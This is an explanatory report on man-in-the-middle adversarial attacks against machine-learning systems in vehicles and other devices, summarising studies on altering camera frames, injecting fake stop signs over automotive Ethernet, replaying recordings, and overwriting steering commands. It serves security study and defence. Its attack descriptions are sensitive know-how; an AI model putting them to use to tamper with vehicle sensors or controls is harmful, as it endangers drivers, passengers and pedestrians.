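# Man-in-the-middle adversarial attacks on sensor, audio and communication channels

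## What a man-in-the-middle adversarial attack is

In a man-in-the-middle adversarial attack, an attacker intercepts data between its source and the system that uses it, and alters the data so that the system makes a mistake. Targets include cars that steer by camera, voice assistants, remote-controlled robots and programs that query an AI model over the internet. The name combines "man-in-the-middle", an old term from network security, with "adversarial attack", a newer one from machine learning.

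The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *man-in-the-middle attack (MitM)* as one in which an attacker sits between two communicating parties to intercept the data they exchange, change it, or both. (NIST is moving to "machine-in-the-middle" and "on-path attack", and some papers write person- or human-in-the-middle, all with the same meaning.) In the usual illustration, Alice and Bob each believe they have a direct line to the other, but both lines end at the attacker, who poses as Bob to Alice and as Alice to Bob. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a manual for people who write internet standards, treats this as an attack on the identity of the parties more than on the data stream.

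In the systems this report covers, at least one of the parties is usually a machine. Data travel along a channel, which may be a cable, a vehicle's internal network, a radio link or an internet connection. An endpoint is the device or program at either end of the channel. The consumer is whatever acts on the data when they arrive, which may be a program, a controller or sometimes a person.

The newer idea is the adversarial example. A neural network that reliably recognises stop signs can get one wrong after a change to the picture that a person would hardly notice, if someone has chosen the change to fool that network. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines adversarial examples as inputs that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. Feeding them to a trained model is called "evasion", which NIST classes as a violation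 of integrity.

A man-in-the-middle adversarial attack combines interception with adversarial examples, and each makes up for a limitation of the other. An adversarial pattern printed on a sign has to work despite distance, glare and camera angle. An interceptor can avoid these problems by directly changing the numbers the model receives as input. Without knowledge of machine learning, an interceptor can still swap or scramble a picture, but may have trouble making a change that fools the model and looks ordinary to everything else.

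### One frame, from lens to steering command

Light passes through a camera's lens and a mosaic of colour filters onto the image sensor. A circuit turns the charge at each spot into a number, and the camera sends the numbers as a stream of bits over a cable to an image processor. The processor rebuilds the full colours, removes noise and scales the picture for the driving software. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of the security of this chain in autonomous vehicles, adds that some signals travel back to the camera, because the software also adjusts settings such as exposure.

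The small research cars tested in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) turn a camera frame into a driving command in a few steps. The software keeps the lower half of the frame, where the road is, shrinks it and passes it to a neural network, which outputs a single point that estimates where the road is heading. A controller converts the point's sideways position into a steering angle and uses its height to set the speed. The wheels get a new command every 50 milliseconds. A full-size autonomous car has more stages. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes software that tracks other road users, plans a path as a series of waypoints and then converts the curve of that path into a steering angle.

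An attacker can alter the data at several places along the way:

| Where | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|
| Before the sensor | The light, sound or radio waves that reach it |
| On the sensor link | The digital frame on its way to the computer |
| Inside the computer | The prepared image just before the model, or the model's output just after it |
| On the command link | The steering and speed commands on their way to the motors |
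| To and from a remote model | The query going out, or the answer coming back |

The last row applies to machines that run some of their computation on a remote computer. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025), a survey of attacks on robots and similar machines, identifies the wireless connections to cloud servers and remote control units as the danger, particularly where the encryption is weak.

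Nguyen and colleagues attacked the same car at several of these places, with ten short runs per attack. Overwriting the model's output on its way to the controller moved the steering value by 0.72 on average from its normal level. Perturbing the image just before it reached the model moved the value by 0.42, and projecting false lane lines onto the track moved it by 0.27. Delaying or dropping frames cut the frame rate by about 75% but moved the steering value by less than 0.1.

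Those numbers are not a ranking of danger. Anyone who can write the steering command can set it to any value, so the 0.72 partly reflects what the experimenters chose. The cars also moved at about walking pace. The study assumes the attacker is already inside the car's software, so it measures the effects of altered data but not how hard it is to get in.

A car is a closed loop, meaning that its actions change what its sensors report next. If one frame is false, the controller can correct the car's course using the next genuine frame, but it can't do so if the next frame is also false. Nguyen and colleagues point to earlier work in which attacks made an object detector fail more than 70% of the time but could still leave the vehicle's behaviour unchanged when tracking, planning and control were also running. An attack's success rate against a model alone is therefore weak evidence of how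 the vehicle will behave.

### The definitions in symbols

Write f for the model and x for a genuine input. In the notation of Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models*, an altered input x̂ is an adversarial example of x if

f(x̂) ≠ f(x), while ‖x̂ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The first part means that the output changes, and the second keeps the change to the input small. The double bars denote the size of the adversarial perturbation x̂ − x, and the subscript p sets how that size is measured. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the two images, treated as lists of numbers. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single pixel. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a budget of 4 under the p = ∞ measure lets each pixel change by at most four levels.

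For the man-in-the-middle version the condition is just

f(g(x)) ≠ f(x),

where g stands for whatever the attacker does to the data in transit. There is no ε here. The function g may add a faint perturbation, but it may equally paste in a patch or replace the frame altogether. It may also return a frame from ten seconds ago, in which case g needs a memory. A budget comes back in only if someone or something is checking. No human looks at the frames on the cable between a camera and a driving computer, so a change that would be glaring on a screen can go through, unless software at the far end is built to notice it.

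For a model that outputs a steering angle, the formula's "differs" is too broad, since even a speck of dust can change the third decimal. The definition should count an attack only if the angle changes by more than a stated amount. The formula also compares the altered output with the model's own earlier output, which may already have been wrong. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, compare it with the correct label instead, and call an attack targeted when the output must equal a specific label chosen by the attacker.

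Neither formula covers attacks on the command link, where the attacker leaves the input x alone and changes the output f(x) after the model has produced it. This attacker doesn't have to fool the model and so needs no machine learning. An attacker between a user and a remote model may be able to alter both the query and the answer.

### Physical spoofing leaves the transmission alone

Physical spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal before it makes its measurement. Cao and colleagues did this with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the echoes of its own laser pulses. They fired extra pulses at it, and the sensor recorded points where there was nothing. They note that such an attack does not "interfere with the processing and transmission of the digital sensor measurement". Other examples are the projector in the experiments on small cars and a device that sends false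 ultrasonic echoes to a parking sensor.

A spoofer is limited by the physics of the sensor. Cao and colleagues could cover a horizontal angle of only 8 degrees, a limit that an attacker on the lidar's data cable would not face. When they copied the spoofing patterns of earlier work, none of them made the car's perception software report an obstacle. They succeeded only when they used full knowledge of the model to choose the false points, at first in 30% of attempts and in about 75% after they improved the search. But a spoofer does not need access to the vehicle's internal systems. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability a spoofer needs as low for cameras and ultrasonic sensors, medium for lidar, and medium to high for radar.

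Protecting the link does not stop spoofing, because the sensor accurately measures a false signal and the link transmits that measurement unaltered. Comparing several sensors can help against both spoofing and interception, since an attacker would have to falsify all their readings consistently. Much of the literature on "sensor attacks" is about spoofing, and its results need further argument before they can be applied to interception.

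### What a threat model has to state

A threat model lists what the attacker can do. Rescorla and Korver write that its purpose is to identify the threats that matter and to rule others explicitly out of scope. For data in transit, the first entry is the attacker's position, meaning where on the path they sit and how they got there.

The risk of a man-in-the-middle attack can depend on where the attacker gains access. Among the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues reviewed, one describes an attack on the physical connection between the camera and the device that processes its images. They rated the attack's impact as major but its overall risk as low, because it requires custom hardware, several experts and access within ten centimetres. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, instead assume that the attacker gets in through another computer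 on the vehicle's network, that no keys protect the camera link, and that there is too little time to alter a frame as it arrives. The low rating fits an attack that requires cutting a cable much better than one launched over a shared network.

A passive attacker in that position only reads the traffic, while an active one may also insert, alter, hold back or delete messages. An active attacker does not always have all of these abilities. For example, someone who can send forged packets into a network cannot necessarily see, let alone stop, the genuine ones.

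The threat model should also state how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its structure and parameters, and can calculate which changes to the input will change the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most observe inputs and outputs. How much an intercepting attacker observes depends on the channel. An attacker who intercepts traffic to and from a remote model sees both inputs and outputs, while one on a camera cable sees the inputs but may never see an output.

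The attacker also has limited time. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame, and a perturbation that takes longer to compute arrives too late for its frame. One of Nguyen and colleagues' methods improves the perturbation in repeated steps. Because it ran on the car's own processor, it raised the processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 68.5%. An attacker with separate hardware would spare the car that load but face the same deadline.

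The last entry is whether secret keys protect the link, and whether the attacker has them. Internet engineers usually assume that the computers at each end of a link are secure and that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between them. The tests on small research cars instead assume that the attacker is inside the computer. Rescorla and Korver call protection in that situation extraordinarily difficult, and a defence that works against an attacker on the channel may do nothing against one inside the computer.

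### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data, integrity means that the data arrive unaltered, and freshness means that they are current. Gupta and Passerone list man-in-the-middle attacks as directly affecting confidentiality and integrity but not availability, which means that a system keeps working when needed. That looks too narrow, since an attacker who can alter frames in transit can usually drop them as well.

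Confidentiality is the least important security property for a car's camera, since anyone on the pavement can see the same road. The harm comes when the controller acts on a false frame, or on a true one that is out of date. Voice calls and queries to a remote model are different because their content may be private. Secrecy still has some value on a camera link, as an attacker who can read the traffic can study it or record it for later use.

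Encryption alone protects only confidentiality. Rescorla and Korver describe how an attacker without the key can splice encrypted traffic so that the receiving machine decrypts it for the attacker, and they advise always combining encryption with message authentication. The standard tool is the message authentication code, a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key and attaches to the message. The receiver, who holds the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the tags. If anyone has changed even one bit of the message, the tags will almost certainly differ, and nobody without the key can realistically produce a new tag that matches. This protection depends on sharing the key with the right party. If Alice has unknowingly agreed on a key with the attacker, the tags will match even on messages the attacker has altered.

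A valid authentication tag does not show that a message is new. In a replay attack, an attacker resends recorded genuine data as if it were current. The attacker does not need to understand the recording. In one of Rescorla and Korver's examples, an attacker captures an encrypted order for a stock trade and sends it a second time, and the trade goes through twice.

Machine-learning detectors also have trouble with replayed data, which look normal because they were recorded during normal operation. *CITADEL* (2026), a study of a system that detects radio jamming in industrial networks, tests an attacker at the gateway between the sensors and the second stage of the detector. Replayed measurements evaded that stage 93.7% of the time, a poor result for the detector against an attack that requires no knowledge of the model. Random alterations evaded it at most 13.5% of the time, but random noise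 is a weak attack, and a perturbation computed for that particular model might well have narrowed the gap.

*CITADEL* proposes a remedy outside the detector, in which each batch of measurements carries a number that the sender uses only once, and the receiver rejects any batch whose number has already appeared. The tag has to cover that number, or the attacker could replace it with a new one. If the numbers count upwards, the receiver can also detect missing batches from gaps in the sequence. A batch that the attacker only delays by half a second still has an unused number and a valid tag, so to catch it the receiver also needs a clock and a limit on how old a batch may be.

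## Altering data in real time

An attacker on a live channel sees each frame only once, whereas most research on adversarial examples assumes a fixed collection of images that the attacker can return to as often as needed. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) describes the example of a man-in-the-middle between a car's sensors and its controller. The attacker must decide whether to alter each item as it arrives, and cannot retry if the attempt fails. The attacker usually knows only part of how the model works, and may have no chance to query it first.

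Mladenovic and colleagues also limit how many items the attacker may alter, because each altered item raises the risk that a monitoring system will notice. The attacker can alter k of n items and wants to choose those where an attack is most likely to work. This is a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. A good rule is to reject the early candidates, note how good the best of them were, and then accept later ones who beat that standard. Mladenovic and colleagues proved that, on long streams, a rule of this type secures on average at least 42.7% (for k = 2) or 47.7% (for k = 4) of the value available to someone who could see the whole stream in advance.

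The proof assumes that the items arrive in random order. Video frames don't, since the frames next to one that is easy to attack are probably easy to attack too. The limit on k also matters only if the channel is monitored. On an unmonitored camera cable, the attacker can alter every frame, and the difficulty is doing it fast enough.

### Why a fresh search for each frame fits badly

The standard white-box method starts from the genuine image. It calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would push the model's output further from the right answer, shifts all the pixels a little in those directions, and repeats. Each round runs the model forwards and then backwards. Nguyen and colleagues put the computation for one round at about 2.3 times that of an ordinary run of the model, and for ten rounds at about 23 times. A driving computer that needs most of the frame interval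 for one ordinary run does not have time for this.

A black-box attacker cannot compute the model's gradients, so the attacker usually submits many slightly different versions of the input and compares the outputs. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why this works poorly for an interceptor. The attacker must collect many outputs before the attack starts, which may be impossible without setting off an alarm. The resulting perturbation also works only on the input it was computed for, so each new frame needs a new search.

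An attacker can save time by using fewer rounds. On Nguyen and colleagues' small car, a one-round attack raised processing time by only 24% and still moved the steering value by 0.27 on average, about two-thirds as far as the ten-round attack. But replacing the frame with a synthetic picture of a road moved the steering value by 0.34 and hardly affected the frame rate. A perturbation is therefore mainly worth using when something checks the frames. The published methods save time by doing most of the work before the data start arriving.

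### One perturbation for many inputs

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern v that works on many different inputs. In symbols,

f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most x, while ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε.

"Most x" means most inputs of a certain kind, such as photographs of everyday objects or video frames from one road. For a model that outputs a steering angle, the first condition becomes |f(x + v) − f(x)| > δ, where δ is the smallest change that counts as a success. The attacker computes v once and then only has to add it to each input. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this takes about 150,000 additions, which is trivial for a modern processor.

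*Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) added a single pattern to 50,000 photographs, with a maximum strength of 5% of the image's own. The pattern changed the labels that four well-known classifiers gave to between 84% and 91% of the pictures. This effect is surprising because random noise of similar strength only slightly reduced the classifiers' accuracy. The four classifiers date from 2012 to 2015, so the percentages may not hold for newer models.

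Researchers have since extended universal perturbations from classifiers to object detectors and models that label every pixel, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). That paper found no earlier tests on driving systems built around vision-language models, which process images and text together.

In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) attacked older driving models using recorded video. With full knowledge of the model, they computed one pattern per video to disturb steering and speed together. Across 14 urban videos, the average steering error was 29.2 degrees for one model, 25.6 for a second and only 3.5 for a third. Intercepting a live link would be harder, because the attacker would have to prepare the pattern before the video existed.

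In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (2022), Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström put a device between a USB camera and a computer running YOLO, a fast object detector that draws a box around each object it finds. The device added the same pattern, called a universal perturbation, to every picture. To test how well the pattern carried over to new places, they prepared it on only the first of seven maps in CARLA, a driving simulator, and measured its effect on 30-second driving videos from all seven.

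| CARLA map | Average number of boxes per frame |
|---|---|
| 1 (used to prepare the pattern) | 346 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 70 |
| 6 | 67 |
| 7 | 35 |

The average for the six other maps is about 60, roughly a sixth of the figure for the first. The pattern still works in unfamiliar streets, weather and light, but much less well, and the loss varies by a factor of four from map to map. All seven maps come from the same simulator, and real streets may differ more from each other than these do. The attack is also white-box, because the attacker needs the model's parameters to prepare the pattern. Wu and colleagues write that the attack makes no assumption about access to the detection system, but that is true only of access to the computer.

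They counted boxes because the usual score for object detectors, mean average precision, hides what an attacker has done. This score compares the detector's boxes with the objects that are really there. It drops to about zero if the detector draws hundreds of boxes around empty road, and it also drops to about zero if the detector draws none. A car might brake hard for the invented objects and drive straight into the vanished ones. The score also mixes the attacker's effect with the model's own mistakes. Wu and colleagues split the total error into two parts, which in the notation used earlier is

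f(x̂) − truth = [f(x̂) − f(x)] + [f(x) − truth].

The first bracket is the effect of the attack, and the second is the error the detector would have made anyway. Counting boxes makes it easy to tell invented objects from vanished ones. It doesn't show whether the boxes lie in the car's path or stay in place from one frame to the next, both of which affect route planning.

### Generators trained in advance

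Unlike a universal perturbation, a generative model can adapt the attack to each image, and it still works quickly because its slow training is finished before the attack begins. Wang and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Some systems already contain such a pair, for example to save bandwidth in a network of wireless sensors. Wang and colleagues replaced the decoder with a malicious one whose rebuilt images resemble the originals but cause the classifier that receives them to assign the wrong label.

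The experiments covered four settings, depending on whether the attacker knew the internals of the encoder, the classifier, both or neither. The test images were handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour photographs from CIFAR10. In the results below, the attacker chose in advance which wrong label the classifier should give.

| What the attacker knows | Average success, MNIST | Average success, CIFAR10 |
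|---|---|---|
| Encoder and classifier | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Classifier only | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Encoder only | 38.2% | 58.6% |
| Neither | 37.6% | 58.1% |

The attack's success depended heavily on whether the attacker knew the classifier, and almost not at all on whether they knew the encoder. The paper's headline success rate of above 95% comes from the first two rows. An attacker who did not know the classifier had to train the decoder against their own substitute, and the result carried over to the real classifier only part of the time. Attacks that accept any wrong label generally carried over better. Even the CIFAR10 figures in the lower rows may overstate the attacker's success, since the substitute had the same image-processing layers as the real classifier and differed only near the output. The two MNIST classifiers were less alike, and the success rate was lower.

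The malicious decoder was also fast, taking 0.2 milliseconds per digit and 0.35 per photograph. The fast gradient sign method, a standard single-step attack, took nearly two seconds, so the paper reports a speedup of about 10,000 times. A more thorough search method took about a minute.

Two seconds is suspiciously long for one round on an image of this size, though. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same method on larger images, using a small car's onboard computer, and it added only about a quarter to the processing time of each frame. Much of the two seconds was probably software overhead, so the factor of 10,000 is weak evidence of how long a well-written one-round attack would take. The comparison with the minute-long search is more convincing, because that method does need many rounds.

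The small images also limit what the study shows about cameras. A CIFAR10 photograph is 32 pixels square and consists of 3,072 numbers. A frame from the camera on Nguyen and colleagues' car, at 640 by 480 pixels, has 300 times as many. A decoder for such frames would have to be much larger and slower, and it would have to rebuild road scenes convincingly. Even at 32 pixels the rebuilt photographs were blurry, and on average they differed from the originals about 30 times as much as those from the minute-long search. Wang and colleagues worked with separate still images and did not tap a live link. Their experiment supports the principle that an attacker can do the slow computation beforehand, but it does not establish that the method would work on a vehicle's camera.

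### Policies for image streams

A generator that treats each frame separately cannot detect how fast a vehicle is moving or whether the attack is succeeding. *Learning Image Attacks toward Vision Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris, 2021) adds a policy, a learned rule for choosing the next action based on the situation so far. The policy keeps a running summary of earlier frames and uses it to estimate motion. It then selects where in the image a false object should appear, and a generator produces the perturbation.

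They trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and is rewarded for those that bring it closer to a goal. The reward was based on the vehicle's movement, so the policy learned to misdirect the vehicle rather than merely confuse its detector. The attacker needed the camera stream but no separate data on the vehicle's position or speed.

The trained generator produced a perturbation in 7.0 milliseconds, while a ten-round search took 307.5 milliseconds on the same computer. The control loop ran ten times a second, so the search would have finished about three frames late. Yoon and colleagues could therefore test the search only on stored images, where it did no better than the generator by their measure of attack quality.

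### The time available for each frame

Besides the universal pattern, Wu and colleagues tested a version that adapts the perturbation to each frame. It ran at 12.44 frames a second, or about 80 milliseconds per frame, which left about 20 milliseconds to spare on a video stream of 10 frames a second. At 30 frames a second, the same computation would take 2.4 times the 33 milliseconds available.

The method reached this speed by reusing the previous frame's perturbation and refining it once, which works because neighbouring frames look alike. Wu and colleagues measured the speed on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The device in their camera demonstration was a much smaller computer that added a pattern computed elsewhere, so they did not show that a device on the cable could adapt the perturbation fast enough by itself.

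An attacker who keeps up with the stream can still delay it. If the attacker finishes altering each frame before passing it on, the picture reaches the detector at least 80 milliseconds late. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 1.1 metres in that time. Adding a universal pattern or pasting in a prepared picture of a road sign avoids nearly all of this delay. Some attackers on speech channels instead save time by predicting the sound that is about to arrive.

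More recent attacks edit the scene instead of adding perturbations. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) removed pedestrians from the video of a fixed roadside camera by covering each one with an earlier view of the same patch of ground. The altered frame closely resembles a real picture of the empty road, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector. The attack reduced the number of pedestrians detected by YOLO by 97.6% at the lower of two resolutions and by 91.2% at the higher. With a second detector, which often mistook background for people, the number fell by about 87%.

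Removing the pedestrians took between 74 and 172 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre graphics card. Hasan and colleagues compare this with a limit of 100 milliseconds for safety-critical messages between roadside equipment and vehicles, and call the attack "near real time". With YOLO, the attack took about 97 milliseconds even at the higher resolution. But if the limit covers the whole path from camera to warning, that leaves only about 3 milliseconds for the genuine detector.

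The test material was also easier to handle than a live feed. It consisted of 191 daylight frames from one test site, taken two seconds apart, and the success rates exclude frames that had no clean earlier view. The method needs a stationary camera, so it would not transfer directly to a moving car.

### Wrong detections and wrong driving

Wu and colleagues measured the detector's output but did not connect the detector to a vehicle, so it is hard to guess how a car would respond to 346 boxes in a frame. It might brake, or its software might treat so many objects as a fault and discard them. A tracker that accepts an object only after it appears in several consecutive frames could remove many of the false ones.

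The steering errors in *UniAda* are more closely related to driving but have a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's outputs with and without the perturbation on recorded video, which does not change in response to steering. In a closed loop, the camera of a car that turned 29 degrees off course would soon record a different scene, in which the same pattern might work better, worse or not at all. Hasan and colleagues likewise counted missing pedestrians without testing whether a vehicle failed to stop.

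Yoon and colleagues measured movement in a simulator. In two scenarios, a drone flew towards a car and the attacker tried to drive it away or push it to the right. In the third, one car followed another and the attacker tried to make the follower lose track of the car ahead. The follower used a Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing noisy measurements over time, so a few false detections should not have been enough to mislead it. Each run was scored by how well the attack met its goal, with 100 points for a collision in the car-following scenario. Over ten runs of that scenario, the score averaged 1.5 without the attack and 70.9 with it, which suggests most of the attacked runs ended in a crash. The differences in the two drone scenarios were also statistically significant.

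The attacker in these runs had considerable advantages. The generator was trained on a copy of the victim's detector, and the policy was trained in the same simulated setting, for 40 runs in the car-following case and 2,000 in one of the drone cases. The victims steered by camera alone, with no second sensor to check it against. Someone attacking an unfamiliar vehicle on a real road would have to develop a working policy without that training, or find a simulator close enough to the real vehicle to train it in.

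## Camera links in vehicles

To use any of these methods on a car, an attacker first has to gain access to the link between the camera and the driving computer. How hard that is depends mainly on the type of link.

Many cameras send their pictures over CSI-2, a short-distance serial interface. When the computer is further away, manufacturers often convert the signal to a proprietary format and send it over a coaxial cable, according to Kühr and colleagues. Other cameras use automotive Ethernet, a version of the Ethernet used in offices. A serial cable joins only two devices, so an attacker usually needs physical access to it. On Ethernet, the camera shares switches with other computers in the car, and an attacker who has hacked one of them may be able to reach the camera's traffic without physical access to the cable.

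### Links without authentication

On either type of link, the computer may be unable to check where a picture came from. *Signing Right Away* (2025), which argues for securing pictures at the sensor, describes how a device spliced into a CSI-2 link can replace the camera's video with fake video that the computer accepts as genuine.

*Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack* describes a smaller change on the same kind of link. The experimenters added an interfering signal that drew a pattern on part of the picture. The pattern activated a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker has trained into a model. The attack succeeded 92% of the time against a traffic-sign recognition model. But it requires access to the wiring and to the model's training, and few attackers would have both.

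*Hacking Automotive Ethernet Cameras* (2025), by the automotive security company PlaxidityX, reports a bench test of an Ethernet rear-view camera that carmakers were already using. The company connected the camera to two virtual computers, one standing in for the driver-assistance system and the other for a hacked device on the same network. The hacked device sent the camera a command to stop streaming and transmitted an old recording in its place. The camera carried out commands from any sender, and the receiving computer accepted any video that appeared to come from the camera's address.

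PlaxidityX says the video is hard to authenticate because a driving system has to process each frame quickly. A message authentication code has to cover every byte, and the camera on Peri and Wool's test car produces about 2.4 million bytes per frame, or 47 million a second at 20 frames a second. But the need for speed doesn't explain why the command channel also lacked authentication. That channel carries only short, occasional messages, and PlaxidityX concludes that it could tolerate the delay. The designers probably trusted everything inside the car. Marazzi, Longari and colleagues (2024) write in *Securing LiDAR Communication through Watermark-based Tampering Detection* that vehicles' on-board networks generally lack integrated security measures.

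### An injected stop sign

Peri and Wool consider a thief who wants to stop a vehicle safely in order to rob it. Sending commands directly to the brakes is hard because carmakers often put filtering gateways in front of the CAN bus, the network that carries a car's control messages. Even with access, the thief would have to coordinate the brakes, gears and engine in changing traffic. The driver-assistance software can already stop the car, so the thief only needs to show it a stop sign.

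The test car was a Kia Niro whose sensors fed a computer running experimental driver-assistance software. Its camera used GigE Vision, an industrial standard for sending video over Ethernet. The attack assumes a break-in through another computer on the car's network. Peri and Wool cite earlier cases of such break-ins but did not carry one out. They ran their attack tool on the computer connected to the camera.

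They injected false images in three ways:

- **Full frame:** the attacker briefly stops the camera and sends prepared pictures in its place.
- **Stripe:** the camera keeps running, and the attacker replaces a horizontal band of the frame with a band from a prepared picture that contains the sign.
- **Patch:** the attacker copies a band from the previous genuine frame, pastes only the sign into it and substitutes it for the same band of the current frame. Everything around the sign is real but one frame old.

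None of these attacks requires editing a frame in transit, which Peri and Wool assume is too slow. They are also not adversarial perturbations, because the altered picture contains a stop sign and a detector that reports one is working correctly. The attacker therefore needs no knowledge of the model, whereas the universal perturbation that Wu and colleagues added to a USB camera's pictures depended on the detector's parameters.

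Peri and Wool ran the pictures through MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, to check whether a car would detect the sign. The network reliably recognised a stop sign that occupied 135 of the frame's 1,216 rows (about 11%) and a red light that occupied 65 (about 5%).

The experiments used recognition by MobileNet as a proxy for braking, and no car stopped because of an injected sign. Peri and Wool estimate that the software would have to keep recognising the sign for 2.58 to 5.25 seconds to stop the vehicle, which is 52 to 105 consecutive frames at 20 frames a second. A real sign grows and moves towards the edge of the picture as the car approaches it. In the larger tests with stripes and patches, Peri and Wool instead pasted a randomly chosen sign into each frame of recorded video. Software that tracks signs from frame to frame might reject such a sequence, although an attacker could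 prepare a more convincing one.

### Whether other sensors would catch it

Many cars have several cameras, and some also have radar or lidar. Sensor fusion combines their readings into one picture of the surroundings. Peri and Wool argue that this doesn't protect against an attacker who controls only one camera, because many vehicles follow a "safety first" principle and react to a confident detection from any single sensor, even if the others detect nothing.

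Peri and Wool's argument depends on how the vehicle combines its sensors. Suppose n sensors can each detect an obstacle and the car brakes when at least k of them report one. An attacker who wants a false stop must alter k channels, while one who wants to hide a real obstacle must alter n − k + 1. These numbers add up to n + 1, so raising k makes a false stop harder to cause but a real obstacle easier to hide. "Safety first" corresponds to k = 1, where altering one channel is enough for a false stop but hiding an obstacle requires altering all n. The argument is sound for Peri and Wool's thief, but the same principle would protect against an attacker trying to cause a crash by hiding a pedestrian from the sensors.

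Fusion may not help with stop signs and red lights because a radar can't read a sign and a lidar can't tell whether a traffic light is red. If only one camera faces the sign, n is 1 and there is nothing to compare its image with. A second camera or a map of known signs and lights would provide a check if the attacker can't alter that data too.

Peri and Wool cite *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that real vehicles behave this way. In that study, a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device, treated images of objects that appeared for a few milliseconds as real. A false road sign hidden in a billboard advertisement made Tesla's Autopilot stop suddenly. The Mobileye result provides little evidence about fusion because that device relies on a single camera. The Tesla result is more relevant, but it concerns one manufacturer's software from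 several years ago. It also suggests that an injection much shorter than Peri and Wool's 2.58 seconds could at least start the car braking.

A more recent experiment shows that not every vehicle follows the "safety first" principle. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, put malware inside the lidar of an autonomous vehicle that had working cameras and ran unmodified production software. When the malware removed a traffic barrel's points from the lidar data, the vehicle drove into the barrel. When it added nonexistent people, the vehicle took evasive action and eventually abandoned its route.

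If detection by any one sensor had been enough to stop this vehicle, the cameras should have prevented the collision. Hallyburton and Pajic suspect that the software relied heavily on lidar for nearby obstacles. Alternatively, the camera software may never have recognised the barrel. They did not inspect the software to find out, and they demonstrated each effect only once.

Their explanation is consistent with other work on lidar. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces attacks step by step from the sensor to the vehicle's movement, and several of the lidar attacks it covers cause a collision only if the vehicle's sensor fusion relies mainly on lidar. In a vehicle that relies mainly on cameras, an attacker on the camera link might have the same advantage.

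Fusing camera and lidar data makes some attacks harder. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, describes the combination as very robust against a wide range of attacks. Researchers at Duke University still confused it by adding a few false lidar points in front of or behind a real object. Gupta and Passerone explain that this type of attack keeps the lidar data consistent with the camera image. Distance is hard to judge from a camera image, so the image gives the software little reason to reject an object that lidar places nearer or further away than it is.

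### Altering the image or the command

Peri and Wool's thief alters the model's input. Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attacker who changes the model's output. They used two small research cars, a JetRacer and a Yahboom, which followed a track using ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network that they had retrained for the task. Each run consisted of five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. All the figures below come from the Yahboom.

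| Attack | Steering deviation (mean ± standard deviation) | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 ± 0.01 | – | – |
| Model's output overwritten | 0.72 ± 0.71 | +2% | −0.3% |
| Noise added to the image | 0.20 ± 0.05 | +8% | −1% |
| Image replaced with a synthetic road | 0.34 ± 0.07 | +9% | −1% |
| Perturbation, one round | 0.27 ± 0.11 | +24% | −21% |
| Perturbation, ten rounds | 0.42 ± 0.16 | +3,360% | −69% |
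| Frames delayed | 0.07 ± 0.03 | +1,317% | −75% |
| Frames dropped | 0.08 ± 0.06 | +25% | −75% |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.27 ± 0.13 | −7% | +4% |

Steering deviation is how far the steering value during the attack is from its average in runs without an attack. It is a number inside the software, not an angle or a distance on the track. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure the path the car took or count how often it left its lane.

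Overwriting the model's output took almost no computation. An attacker who alters the image has to find pixel values that make the network produce the desired steering value, which takes knowledge of the model or many attempts, and may still fail. An attacker on the link after the model can write that value directly. Making the model more robust would not help, even if no perturbation could fool it, because the attacker would still replace its correct output.

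The same is true of a full-size car. *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance* (2021) describes researchers overwriting data on the CAN bus of a production Toyota to send it a constant deceleration command. They did this in an isolated area with trained safety operators and used no machine learning. Such an attacker has to get onto the control network, which carmakers defend better than the camera's network, and this is why Peri and Wool's thief prefers the camera.

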